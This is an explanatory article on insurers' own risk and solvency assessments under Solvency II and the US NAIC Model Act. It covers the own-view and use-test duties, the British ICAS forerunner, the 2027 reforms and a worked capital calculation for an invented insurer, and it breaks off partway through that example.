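# Insurers' Own Risk and Solvency Assessment: The Own View of Risk and the Use Test

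## What an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment is and where it came from

An own risk and solvency assessment, or ORSA, is the process by which an insurance company works out for itself which risks it faces and what capital, or other means, it needs to meet them. The insurer identifies its risks, tests how bad years would affect its balance sheet, compares the results with its business plan and decides what to do. The document it sends to its supervisor is a record of this work. Insurance law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States requires all but the smaller insurers to carry out an ORSA regularly, in addition to meeting a capital requirement that the regulator sets, usually by formula.

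### How an insurer becomes insolvent

An insurer collects premiums, invests the money, and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. The amount it sets aside for its obligations to policyholders is called technical provisions. This amount is an estimate because the insurer can't know in advance how many claims it will have to pay. Own funds are the insurer's assets minus its liabilities, plus certain other items that can absorb losses.

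Take an invented insurer of houses and cars, with figures in millions of euros:

| | Start of year | After a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 |
| Technical provisions | 80 | 92 |
| Own funds | 20 | −2 |

Share and bond prices fell, reducing the insurer's assets by 10 million. A run of storms and expensive court awards for injuries added 12 million to what it expects to pay. It is now insolvent, although it still owns 90 million of investments and could go on paying claims for some time. The policyholders whose claims fall due last bear the loss.

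Regulators therefore require insurers to hold a margin of own funds. If the requirement here were 12, the insurer would begin the year with own funds of 20, or 167% of the requirement. A loss of 10 would leave it short of the requirement but still able to cover every claim, so the supervisor could step in before it became insolvent. Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, has a second, lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement. In a memorandum of November 2007 to a House of Lords committee, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, said that a firm below that level would have to stop writing new business unless it could restore its capital quickly.

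### The regulator's number

The main European requirement is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Its definition is in Article 101 of the directive, which EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, reproduces in its online rulebook as *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. The SCR is the "Value-at-Risk" of the insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. If L is the loss of own funds over the next twelve months, the SCR is the amount for which

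P(L ≤ SCR) = 0.995.

The SCR is the loss that only the five worst of a thousand possible versions of the coming year would exceed, which is why insurers speak of a one-in-two-hundred-year event. The figure does not depend on how bad those five years are, or on anything that happens after month twelve. The article requires the SCR to cover at least underwriting risk in non-life, life and health insurance, market risk, credit risk and operational risk. It does not list liquidity risk, the danger that a solvent firm cannot turn assets into cash in time, and it expressly excludes reputation risk and the risk arising from strategic decisions from operational risk.

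Most firms calculate the SCR with the standard formula. The insurer applies a set of prescribed shocks to its balance sheet, such as a fall in share prices or a jump in claims, and records how much of its own funds each would destroy. It then combines the results with prescribed correlations, because the shocks are unlikely all to arrive together. Suppose the invented insurer would lose 8 million from the market shocks and 6 million from the non-life ones. The regulation fixes the correlation between those two at 0.25, so the combined figure is

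√(8² + 6² + 2 × 0.25 × 8 × 6) = √124 ≈ 11.1,

which is less than the simple sum of 14. An addition of 0.9 for operational risk brings the total to the 12 used above.

A firm may instead calculate the SCR with an internal model, its own statistical model of its risks, once the supervisor has approved it. The FSA noted that a firm could also model its larger risks and keep the formula for the smaller ones. The 99.5% standard applies either way.

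American regulators use risk-based capital (RBC), a formula that calculates an insurer's minimum capital by applying set factors to items in its accounts. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reviewed RBC after 2008 and decided to keep it as a backstop because it guarantees that a regulator will act and gives the regulator legal authority to intervene without extensive litigation. A uniform formula suits that job well because a court can check whether a firm has fallen below a number that everyone calculates in the same way.

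Because the formula is uniform, its result may fit a particular firm badly. The International Actuarial Association's *Deriving Value from ORSA* (2015) points out that regulators derive their requirements from large segments of the market and so disregard the specific risks of any one company; for a given insurer the result can be too conservative or too optimistic. Two motor insurers might have equal premiums and reserves, but one covers family cars all over a country and the other a handful of lorry fleets. Unless the supervisor has let one of them substitute its own data, both use the same volatility for motor business, though a single motorway pile-up could wipe out the fleet insurer's profit for the year and barely affect the other's. The formula can therefore be about right for the market as a whole and wrong for both firms. EIOPA explained the reasoning behind its own formula in the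 74-page *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014), and a real firm may differ from any of those assumptions.

### Two ideas: own view and use

Lawmakers created the ORSA to address that misfit. Under its own-view principle, the insurer assesses its risks using its own judgement, and the capital amount it arrives at may differ from the regulatory one. In explaining its guidelines, EIOPA describes the central part of the assessment as the firm's "own view of its risk profile and capital needs" and leaves the firm to decide how to carry it out. The NAIC also stresses the word "own", which it takes to mean that insurers must articulate their own judgement about their risk management and capital. It says there is no mechanical way of doing this and that the reports will vary from company to company.

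Although the assessment is the insurer's own, Article 45 of Solvency II requires it to cover at least three matters. These are the insurer's overall solvency needs, given its risk profile, strategy and risk tolerance limits (how much risk its board has agreed to take); its continuous compliance with the regulatory capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions; and how significantly its risk profile deviates from the assumptions behind the SCR. The insurer must also be able to demonstrate its methods. It may therefore disagree with the formula, as long as it knows that it does and why.

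The second idea is that the firm must use what it finds. Article 45(4) makes the ORSA an integral part of the business strategy and requires the insurer to take it into account, on an ongoing basis, in its strategic decisions. People in the industry often call this duty the use test, which causes some confusion because EU law uses that name for Article 120, which concerns only internal models. Under that article, a firm that wants to calculate its SCR with its own model must show that it uses the model widely and that the model plays an important role in its governance, including its decision-making and the ORSA. Article 226 of the detailed EU regulation, *Support of decision-making and integration with risk management*, adds that the model must support relevant decisions, including the setting of business strategy, and that the board must regularly discuss and review the results.

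The two duties apply to different firms and have different consequences. Article 45(4) requires every insurer under the directive to use its assessment, including the many that have no internal model. Article 120 applies only to firms that have chosen to use an internal model. It is a condition of the supervisor's approval, so a firm that fails it can lose the right to use the model for its SCR. The reasoning behind both duties is much the same. A company that builds a model solely to satisfy a regulator gains from every error that lowers its capital requirement, but if it also relies on the model to price policies and buy reinsurance, those errors cost it money, which gives it a reason to want the model to be right. Below, "use test" means the ORSA duty unless stated otherwise.

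American rules contain no equally direct requirement. One of the NAIC's two goals for the ORSA is that insurers manage risk with techniques "appropriate to support risk and capital decisions". This is an aim for the whole system more than a duty attached to any particular decision.

### The British forerunner

Both ideas were in use in London before either law existed. *Proposed new capital adequacy requirements* (2002), published in the law firm bulletin CMS Law-Now, described an FSA plan under which firms would certify their own additional capital needs. They could use an assessment under the regulator's guidance or, if they met certain conditions, their own economic capital model. The aim was for senior management to determine a minimum level of capital appropriate to the firm's business risks and controls.

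The FSA introduced the Individual Capital Adequacy Standards (ICAS) regime at the end of 2004. Each insurer produced an Individual Capital Assessment, which the FSA reviewed before replying with Individual Capital Guidance, its own capital figure for that firm. Mondaq's *A stabilising effect the ICAS framework in action* explained that the standard was enough capital to withstand events of a severity seen once in two hundred years, and reported that firms found it hard to anticipate what the FSA expected of a submission. Solvency II later adopted the same standard. Jackson (2005), in *Insurance Market Update December 2005*, wrote that firms, nearly a year into the regime, were busy calculating the capital number, and that over the next couple of years the challenge would become embedding it in their risk management, which the FSA already called the "Use Test".

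By October 2005 the FSA had given guidance to seven life and 20 general insurance firms or groups, and it was not wholly content. Some firms, Canadian Underwriter reported, leaned too heavily on the actions management would supposedly take in a crisis. The first full round of reviews took some two and a half years. General insurers had put their required capital at £14 billion, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Industry ICA reviews impress regulator*, and the FSA added £1.8 billion. For life insurers it added £7.2 billion, to reach £59.1 billion. Taken together, the regulator's figure was about 14% above the industry's own. (Insurance Times' *Review of insurers' have taken significant steps to delivering risk-based capital management* gives the average guidance as "114% higher" than firms' assessments, which those totals rule out; 114% *of* the assessments would fit.)

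The additions varied widely around the average. The FSA accepted the firm's figure unchanged in more than half of its reviews, but in some it asked for over 50% more. The additions do not prove that the firms were wrong, since the FSA's figure was also a judgement. But nearly all of the FSA's changes were bound to be increases, because the self-assessment fed directly into the capital that the regulator expected a firm to hold, which gave firms a financial reason to keep their figures low. Solvency II removed that link, since the ORSA does not serve to calculate a capital requirement.

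The FSA also said that managers now knew their firms' assessments much better and increasingly used them in business decisions. This may well be true, but the FSA was judging its own reform.

### From London to the two laws

In *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, NAMIC, a trade association of American mutual insurers, says the British started the assessment, the EU took it up, and the NAIC followed in 2012. This outline is correct, but it leaves out others who were involved.

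The European Commission proposed Solvency II in July 2007, and the FSA told the House of Lords committee that the approach it favoured would in many respects reflect the UK's own reforms. That October, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) approved a *Guidance paper on enterprise risk management for capital adequacy and solvency purposes* (2007), which already had a section entitled "Own Risk and Solvency Assessment". EIOPA's predecessor circulated a first draft of the European requirements in May 2008. EIOPA later said that a fundamental aim was to strengthen the board's responsibility not to take on more risk than the company's capital allows. The European Parliament and Council adopted Solvency II, formally *Directive 2009/138/EC*, on 25 November 2009. The Commission had hoped to have it running by October 2012, but it applied from 1 January 2016. On that date the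 British regulator added the formal test for internal models to its rulebook, almost word for word, as the PRA's *Use Test*.

The IAIS meanwhile turned its guidance into a global standard. It has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, and its Insurance Core Principles are the accepted benchmark for supervisors, but they don't bind insurers until a country writes them into its own rules. *ICP 16 Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes*, which the IAIS adopted in October 2011, required supervisors to make insurers perform a regular ORSA and to hold the board and senior management responsible for it. The assessment had to include liquidity risk, which the SCR list omits. The insurer also had to be able to explain any difference between its economic capital (the amount it judges it needs) and the regulatory requirement.

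Adoption since then has been uneven. Of the 67 authorities in the IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024), 64% fully observed the basic ORSA standard and 28% did not observe it at all; several had no such requirement. Supervisors first rated themselves, and reviewers then checked the ratings in a desk-based review. Where the requirement exists, its wording varies. The IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) compares the versions. The European one focuses on the own funds needed to meet solvency needs "at all times", the American one focuses on whether capital can support the risks of the current business plan, and the Swiss one includes integration into strategic planning and decision-making.

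The American ORSA began with AIG. In 2008 AIG Financial Products, a London unit of the group that was not an insurer, took huge losses and nearly brought down the whole holding company. State regulators had supervised the group's individual insurers but could see little of the rest of the group. The NAIC started a review of solvency regulation that year, voted to adopt an ORSA in November 2011, approved a guidance manual in March 2012 and adopted a model law on 12 September 2012 for the states to enact. The second of the ORSA's two goals was to provide a group-wide view of risk and capital. Pooser and Walker (2015), in *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, report that the NAIC studied Solvency II, the IAIS's work, the Basel II rules for banks and the regimes in Australia, Switzerland and Canada. They add that the NAIC had been moving towards examinations focused on risk even before the crisis.

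By 2012 lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic had settled on an unusual requirement that insurers form their own view of their risks. A supervisor can verify a capital requirement by comparing two numbers, but a view is harder to inspect. It is unclear whether a law can make a firm hold one, since a firm without a view can still submit a report, and Pooser and Walker list five consulting firms that were offering to help insurers with theirs. If regulators respond by specifying the contents more closely, the report becomes easier to check but less the insurer's own. NAMIC raised this concern for the industry, and made it a condition of not opposing the American law that no prescribed format should reduce a company's ability "to assess their own risk in their own way". Writing for boards in 2015, the actuaries' association said that the simple concept of reporting on an internal management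 process had already "taken on a life of its own".

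## Who must do the assessment, how often, and what they must file

European law requires an ORSA from almost every insurer, including reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), and scales the work to the firm. American law requires one only from fairly large insurers. In Europe the board approves the result, while in the United States an executive vouches for it with a signature and the board receives a copy.

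| | European Union | United States (NAIC model) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Every insurer and reinsurer under Solvency II | Insurers with annual premiums of $500 million or more, or in groups with $1 billion or more |
| How often | Regularly, and without delay after a significant change in risk profile; EIOPA's guidelines set a minimum of once a year | At least once a year, and whenever the risk profile changes significantly |
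| Documents | Policy, record, internal report, supervisory report | Internal documentation and an ORSA Summary Report |
| What the supervisor receives | The results of each assessment | One summary report a year |
| Who answers for it | The board approves the process and the results | A senior executive signs; the board receives a copy |
| Use in decisions | Article 45(4) makes it a duty | A goal of the system, with no separate duty |

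### The European cycle

Solvency II excludes only very small insurers. From 30 January 2027, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which amends Solvency II, raises the limits for exclusion to €15 million of annual premiums and €50 million of technical provisions. A firm below these limits can still opt in, and authorisation under Solvency II then gives it a single licence for the whole Union.

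Article 45(5) in its original form requires an assessment "regularly" and without delay after any significant change in risk profile, but it doesn't define "regularly" or "significant change". EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which contains its ORSA guidelines, sets the minimum at once a year. Its examples of a significant change include a new line of business, a major amendment to risk tolerance limits or reinsurance, the transfer of a block of policies, and a major shift in the mix of assets. If the invented insurer of houses and cars began to cover lorry fleets in June, it would have to reassess its risks then, without waiting for the annual date. Outside events count too, and EIOPA expects firms to use their stress tests to judge when a change in the economy has altered their risk profile.

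The guidelines call for at least four documents. The board approves a policy that describes how the firm does the assessment, how often it runs stress tests, what standards its data must meet and which events would trigger an extra assessment. For each assessment, the firm keeps a record detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work. The record covers the assumptions and the reasons for them, the capital needed over one year and over a longer period, any action plans, and how the board challenged the results. Once the board has approved the conclusions, the firm shares them with the relevant staff in an internal report. It also sends the results to the regulator in a supervisory report, as Article 45(6) requires.

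The firm can refer to existing documents instead of repeating their contents. If its internal report is detailed enough, it can send that to the supervisor unchanged instead of writing a separate one. EIOPA adds that producing a report or filling in templates is not enough to comply.

A group of insurers must also assess itself as a whole, including member companies that are not insurers and those outside the EU. To avoid overlapping reports, it may ask for permission to produce a single document covering the group and some or all of its insurance subsidiaries. It must then explain how each subsidiary's board takes part in the assessment and approves the outcome, and arrange the text so that each national supervisor can find the part about the company it oversees. Without the requirement about boards, a parent's risk department could write a subsidiary's "own" assessment without the subsidiary's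 directors ever discussing it.

The supervisory report is not public. European insurers publish an annual report on their solvency and financial condition, but it does not have to include the ORSA's results. The 2025 directive creates one small exception, under which most insurers will have to publish whether their assessment found a material exposure to climate change risks.

### The American Model Act

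Each state legislature decides whether to enact the NAIC's model law. The NAIC's leverage is accreditation, which certifies that a state's insurance department meets common standards and allows other states to rely on its work. The ORSA act became an accreditation standard in 2017, according to the NAIC, and NAMIC gives 1 January 2018 as the deadline for enacting it. The title of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 16-029* describes the state's ORSA law as one of the changes "necessary to maintain accreditation". Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* reported that the NAIC also believed the act would make American regulation equivalent to Europe's Solvency II. The states have since enacted it, and the NAIC estimates that they receive about 300 reports a year, some 200 from groups and 100 from single insurers.

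The NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) exempts an insurer with annual premiums below $500 million, provided that its group's premiums are also below $1 billion. Premiums here include those for reinsuring unrelated companies, but not business that the insurer passes on to the federal crop and flood programmes. Because both conditions must hold, three invented insurers would fare as follows:

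| Insurer's premiums | Group's premiums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $800 million | Exempt |
| $300 million | $1.5 billion | Not exempt; the reports must cover every insurer in the group |
| $600 million | $800 million | Not exempt; the report covers this insurer alone |

The commissioner, who heads a state's insurance department, can waive the duty for a firm above the limits or impose it on one below them, for instance after that firm breaches an RBC threshold. A small insurer may therefore carry out its first ORSA when it is already in difficulty, whereas a European insurer of the same size would have been doing one every year.

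An insurer subject to the act must maintain a risk management framework and carry out an ORSA at least once a year, and again whenever its risk profile changes significantly. The European rule is similar but requires more filing. European supervisors receive the results of every assessment, while a commissioner under the act can ask for only one Summary Report a year, even if a sudden change has led to an extra assessment. Groups report to a lead state, which coordinates their supervision. An insurer may also file a report that it or its group has already given to a foreign supervisor, if the information is comparable and in English.

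The chief risk officer, or another executive responsible for risk management, must sign the report. The signatory attests, to the best of their belief and knowledge, that the insurer applies the risk management process the report describes and that the board or one of its committees has received a copy. The attestation has some value because an executive who knew the insurer did not apply the process would be making a false statement to a regulator. But the signatory does not vouch for the risk estimates or for whether capital is adequate, and the directors need not have read the report.

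NAMIC has proposed changing the attestation in the official guidance to say that the report "is being" provided to the board, rather than that it "has been" provided. Its letter, included in the papers for the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), gives the reason that board approval and filing do not always coincide. Under the proposed wording, a regulator could receive the report before the company's directors had seen it.

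Confidentiality takes up more of the act than any other subject. The Summary Report is exempt from open-records laws and from subpoena, and nobody can obtain it for a private lawsuit or use it as evidence in one. The commissioner may use it in regulatory or legal action, and may share it with other regulators, the NAIC or consultants if they agree in writing to keep it confidential. The NAIC may not store the information in a permanent database once it has finished its analysis. The act's stated reason for these protections is that the reports contain trade secrets. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a firm to be candid about its weaknesses, because it isn't revealing them to competitors or to people suing it. But it also prevents policyholders, investors and researchers from reading the reports and judging their quality.

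The only sanction in the act is a daily fine for filing late without just cause, with the amounts left blank for each state to fill in. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 176V* follows this pattern, with a section on failure to file on time. Because there is no fine for a careless assessment, a commissioner who receives one has to pursue it through ordinary analysis and examination.

### The Guidance Manual and the missing sentence

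The act itself hardly describes what a report should contain. It requires consistency with the current edition of a separate manual, so the NAIC can change the contents without going back to the legislatures. The NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2022) divides the Summary Report into three sections:

- Section 1 describes the risk management framework: who is responsible, how the firm identifies and ranks its risks, how much risk it will accept and how it stays within its limits.
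- Section 2 assesses each material risk under normal and stressed conditions, in figures or, where no good method exists, in words.
- Section 3 works out how much capital the group needs, compares this with what it has, and projects its position over the business plan.

The manual leaves the choice of methods largely to the firm. According to the manual, American regulators do not believe there is a standard set of stress conditions that every insurer should test. The manual also calls for the report to draw on the risk information that senior managers and the board already receive, though the firm may change the format for the regulator.

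Neither American text contains a use test like the European one in Article 45(4). The nearest equivalent is in the manual's guidance on Section 3, under which the processes for assessing capital "should be integrated into the insurer's management and decision-making culture". The manual also expects capital assessment to be closely tied to business planning. An examiner could cite these passages against a firm that files its ORSA but doesn't use it. But the examiner would have to show that the assessment isn't integrated into the firm's culture, which is harder than showing that the board bought a rival without consulting it.

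### What changes in Europe in January 2027

The 2025 directive writes the annual assessment into Article 45 itself, where previously only EIOPA's guidelines set the interval. Every insurer will also have to analyse the state of the economy and how it might develop, including at least interest rates, market indices, inflation, links with other financial firms, and catastrophes such as pandemics and climate change. The directive expressly adds liquidity to the European ORSA by requiring insurers to assess whether they could pay policyholders and other creditors on time, even under stress. An insurer with most of its money in office buildings might be comfortably solvent but unable to pay claims on time after a large storm, because buildings take time to sell.

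Firms that use the volatility adjustment must assess how much their own risks differ from the assumptions behind it. The adjustment normally raises the interest rate used to discount liabilities, which lowers technical provisions.

An insurer must provide a further, macroprudential analysis, which concerns the stability of the financial system as a whole, only if the supervisor makes a reasoned request. The insurer considers how system-wide dangers, such as a credit downturn or many investors crowding into the same assets, might affect it, and whether its own activities could disturb markets and become a source of systemic risk. The second task is new, because the original ORSA concerned threats to the insurer. A firm has less reason of its own to look for harm that would fall mostly on others, which may be why the directive lets supervisors demand the analysis.

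Under the new Article 45a, every insurer must determine whether it has a material exposure to climate change risks and demonstrate its conclusion in the ORSA. If the exposure is material, the insurer must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below two degrees Celsius and one in which it goes significantly higher. At least every three years, it must review the scenarios and analyse their effect on its business. The European Parliament and Council explain that such risks either are hard to quantify or develop over a longer period than the one used to calibrate the SCR, and that the ORSA can take better account of them.

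The directive also sets lighter duties for firms classified as "small and non-complex". To qualify, a non-life insurer needs, among other things, annual premiums of no more than €100 million, enough own funds to cover its SCR, and average claims and costs below premiums over the last three years. A life insurer's technical provisions may not exceed €1 billion. A firm that uses an internal model never qualifies. The firm notifies its supervisor, and the classification takes effect if the supervisor does not object within two months (four at the start of the new regime).

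These firms may carry out the ORSA every two years and need not do the macroprudential analysis or build climate scenarios, but they must still determine whether their climate exposure is material. Many captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover its own group's risks, may also use the two-year interval. Other firms can ask their supervisor to approve the two-year interval and the macroprudential exemption, but not the exemption from climate scenarios. A supervisor can withdraw the relief from a small firm if it has serious concerns about the firm, for example because the firm is likely to breach its SCR within three months.

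Even on the longer cycle, a firm must reassess without delay after a significant change in its risk profile. This rule will matter more now because it relies on the firm to notice the change and judge it significant. A small insurer that gradually takes on riskier business could go almost two years without a new assessment.

### Whether it is still the firm's own assessment

Before Solvency II applied, some insurers objected in the consultation on the guidelines that EIOPA's requirements for documents and stress tests went beyond the law and were too detailed. EIOPA replied that not every requirement follows from the wording of Article 45 alone. It argued that a firm cannot plan for possible developments without analysing scenarios, and cannot prepare properly if the scenarios leave out very bad outcomes. That is a fair answer for stress testing, which a firm that took its risks seriously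 would do anyway. It is less convincing for the documents, whose main readers may be outside the firm.

An assessment can still be the firm's own when the rules list topics it must cover. An insurer that must consider inflation can still conclude that inflation hardly matters to it, and the list may alert managers to a danger they had overlooked. Supplying the assumptions interferes more with the firm's own view. Under the 2025 directive, supervisors must share with the firm any macroprudential concerns and "input parameters" relevant to its assessment. They must also combine the results from different insurers and advise on what future assessments should consider. This gives a small risk department information it could not gather alone. But if many insurers adopt the same parameters, their views of risk will grow more alike, and their investments may too, which is one of the dangers the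 macroprudential analysis is meant to detect. In the United States, the manual similarly allows commissioners to comment on a firm's stresses and specify parameters for its economic model.

In 2026 the US debate was about how reports should present capital needs. The NAIC wanted each report to break them down by type of risk, both now and over the business plan, because a single ratio can hide which risks drive the total. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 94% of the industry's assets, replied in a letter included in the NAIC's meeting papers that some life insurers measure risk in one framework and capital in another. For those insurers, it said, dividing the total among risks would be "an artificial exercise". NAMIC also wrote that companies usually plan for total capital rather than capital for each risk.

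The industry also wanted more guidance. At a meeting in June, the ACLI's representative asked for more examples in the manual, including examples of capital breakdowns. An NAIC official answered that regulators were wary of examples because they could become too prescriptive. Firms want to know what will satisfy the regulator, but every answer they get narrows the range of reports that other firms are willing to submit.

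The edited draft of the manual replaced the requirement to give the capital "allocated" to each risk with a summary of how each risk "contributes" to the capital calculation, wording that both associations had offered as a fallback. But it kept the projection over the business plan, which they had asked the NAIC to drop. The NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved the new edition unanimously, in a batch of reports that the NAIC's standards class as technical and noncontroversial. Under the Model Act, the edition takes effect on 1 January 2027.

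The regulators have the better case on the substance, because a board that doesn't know which risks use up its capital can hardly decide which to reduce. The ACLI's objection is strongest for a company that manages its capital only as a total. Such a company will now calculate a breakdown for its report, and unless its managers use the figures, that part of the assessment will serve only the regulator.

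## How an insurer works out what capital it needs on its own view of risk

An insurer has to work out its overall capital need before it can show how much each risk contributes to it. Article 45(1)(a) requires this assessment of overall solvency needs. Article 262 of the Delegated Regulation, the detailed EU regulation under the directive, requires the assessment to be forward-looking. EIOPA's rulebook reproduces the article as *Overall solvency needs*. The insurer must consider the risks it faces now and could face later, and the nature and quality of the own funds or other resources that would cover them. Guidelines 7 to 9 in EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) turn this into a series of steps. The insurer lists its material risks, decides how to deal with each one, quantifies those it will cover with capital, tests the figures against bad scenarios and projects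 them over its business plan. Neither the law nor the guidelines fix the numbers, so the insurer has to make choices at each step.

In April, EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening these guidelines and 12 other sets. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe, counts about 83 deletions among 294 guidelines and says the revised versions take effect on 30 January 2027. The basic duties will remain. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026), which amends the detailed rules from the same date, does not change Article 262. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, notes in its reply, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), that deleting a guideline does little to reduce a firm's work while the underlying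 law stays in force, and that small firms and newcomers may miss the explanations.

### What the regulator's formula gives

A hypothetical insurer has own funds of 180. All figures are in millions of euros and exclude the effects of tax. The insurer covers homes, cars and small businesses, many of them along one stretch of coast, and keeps much of its money in its home government's bonds.

Under the standard formula, the prescribed shocks would cost it 60 for market risk (falls in the value of its investments), 80 for underwriting risk (claims worse than its premiums and technical provisions allow for) and 15 for counterparty risk (reinsurers and other debtors failing to pay). The correlation is 0.25 between market risk and each of the other two, and 0.5 between underwriting and counterparty risk. The general rule for combining risks S₁, S₂ and so on is

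total = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ),

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j, and every risk has a correlation of 1 with itself. In practice the insurer adds up the squares of the amounts and then, for each pair of risks, adds twice the correlation times the product of the two amounts.

| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 60² + 80² + 15² | 10,225 |
| Market with underwriting | 2 × 0.25 × 60 × 80 | 2,400 |
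| Market with counterparty | 2 × 0.25 × 60 × 15 | 450 |
| Underwriting with counterparty | 2 × 0.5 × 80 × 15 | 1,200 |
| Sum | | 14,275 |
| Square root of the sum | √14,275 | 119.5 |

Operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, systems or people, comes to 10. The formula adds it at the end with no allowance for diversification, so the SCR is 129.5. Own funds of 180 are 139% of the SCR.

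The three main risks would add up to 155 if all the correlations were 1, and to 101 if all were zero. The square-root rule is exact only if the losses jointly follow a bell curve or a distribution of similar shape. Storm losses don't, so the rule is an approximation whichever correlations the insurer uses.

### Listing the risks

An insurer's list of risks has to go beyond the formula's headings, which cover most of the large risks but only those the regulator already measures. Guideline 7 covers all material risks, whether or not the firm can quantify them, and EIOPA gives reputational and strategic risk as examples. The insurer also has to consider its dealings with other companies in its group, commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet, and weaknesses in its own governance. The list should also include changes in the law, taxes or the insurance market that could seriously harm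 the firm.

EIOPA expects the work to draw on the whole company. This helps because the people who run a business often know about dangers that the risk department doesn't. At the invented insurer, a claims manager might know that one building firm does nearly all the repairs on the coast, and the sales staff would know that a single broker brings in a third of new customers.

A list of risks can also be too long. The International Actuarial Association wants management to rank the major risks for the board, because they don't all need the same attention. If the broker is number 140 in a register of 200 risks, the directors are unlikely ever to discuss it.

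### Capital, mitigation or both

The insurer decides whether to hold capital against each material risk, reduce the risk by other means, or do both. Under Guideline 7, it should quantify the capital and describe the other means. The invented insurer might decide as follows.

| Risk | Treatment | Where it enters the capital figure |
|---|---|---|
| Storms and other claims | Reinsurance, and capital for the rest | Underwriting |
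| Fall in the price of government bonds | Capital | Market |
| A reinsurer fails to pay | Limit on business with any one reinsurer, and capital | Counterparty |
| Cyberattack on the claims system | Controls and a backup system, and capital | Operational |
| Too little cash after a storm | Minimum holding of assets it can sell quickly | Nowhere |
| Loss of the main broker | Contracts with other brokers | Nowhere |

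Capital can absorb a loss from any cause, including one nobody thought of. But shareholders expect a return on it, and it doesn't make the loss less likely. It is also a poor remedy for some risks. The International Actuarial Association gives the example of liquidity risk, which a firm may be able to measure well but still control better through a sound policy than through capital. Own funds tied up in office buildings can't pay next week's claims. For operational risk, the association thinks carefully designed controls may matter more than the capital a model calculates.

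Mitigation is often cheaper than capital, but it can fail when the insurer needs it. Reinsurance and hedging create credit risk, since the other party may not pay. They can also carry basis risk, which arises when the protection pays out on something other than the insurer's own loss. Suppose the invented insurer bought a contract that paid out if the wind at a certain weather station passed 140 kilometres an hour. A storm could wreck the coast 50 kilometres away while the station stayed almost calm, and the contract would pay nothing.

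Under the European Commission's amendments, from 2027 an insurer that wants to treat the basis risk as immaterial when it calculates its SCR must demonstrate that the protected exposure is similar in nature to its own. It must also show that the two closely follow each other in value across a comprehensive set of scenarios, including ones as severe as the 99.5% standard. This test applies to the regulatory figure, but an insurer would do well to apply it to its own figure too, because EIOPA expects the ORSA to take account of any arrangement that does not really transfer the risk.

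The last two risks in the table are the most likely to be overlooked because they add nothing to the capital figure. EIOPA allows a firm to assess a risk in words where a number would be spurious, as long as the firm can give its reasons. The assessment would then cover the broker risk in a paragraph, and someone would have to be responsible for signing the contracts with the other brokers.

### Choosing a method

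The insurer next needs a way to measure the risks it will cover with capital. EIOPA accepts anything from simple stress tests to a statistical model of the firm's economic capital. Such a model need not meet the standards for internal models used to calculate the SCR. For small and medium-sized firms with simple risks, EIOPA does not intend the assessment to be more complex than the SCR calculation.

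Directors can follow a simple stress test and argue with it. But it estimates the loss from only one chosen event, and gives little indication of how likely that loss is or how it combines with others. A full model handles combinations much better, but fewer people understand it. The International Actuarial Association warns that complex models bring a risk of their own, and calls for independent validation and for controls on the data, the assumptions and any changes. Cost also matters. Clarke, Glynn and Bowler (2024), in *10 years of ORSA*, report that some Irish insurers still ran their projections on the spreadsheets they had built when Solvency II began. The three are consultants at Milliman, which helps firms with their ORSAs. They suggest a simplified model that is somewhat less precise but gives almost instant results, and advise checking its output regularly against actual results.

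EIOPA permits an insurer to start from the standard formula if it demonstrates that the formula suits the risks of its business, but says the insurer cannot simply rely on the regulatory requirement being adequate. The formula's history supports that advice. Many firms will still be tempted to change little or nothing in the formula, and their reasons are reasonable ones. They have to run it anyway, their staff know it, and the supervisor can't easily object to it.

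When the formula came into force in 2016, it assumed that positive interest rates could not turn negative and that negative rates could not fall further. Short-term euro rates were already below zero and kept falling. The European Commission now says the assumption may significantly underestimate insurers' exposure, and has changed it from 2027. The formula has also been too cautious in places. It set a correlation of 0.5 between falling interest rates and widening bond spreads, but EIOPA's analysis found that the largest falls in rates had not coincided with the largest widening of spreads, and the Commission has cut the figure to 0.25. An insurer that copied the formula into its own assessment copied both errors, and its view of its risks will change with the formula in January 2027 even though the risks themselves have not changed.

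The invented insurer starts from the formula and changes it in four places.

The insurer's largest investment concern is spread risk, the risk that investors demand a higher yield from a borrower and so push down the price of its bonds. The formula largely leaves this out for government bonds, because it applies a spread shock of zero to EU governments' debt in their own currency. The insurer holds 150 of its government's bonds, whose price would fall by about 4% for each percentage point rise in the yield. If the yield rose by two points, the bonds would lose about 12. The insurer cautiously assumes that this loss would coincide with its other market losses, so it adds the full 12 to the formula's 60, which makes 72. The two-point rise is a judgement, but not an extreme one, since some governments' yields rose by much more in the euro-area debt crisis of 2010 to 2012.

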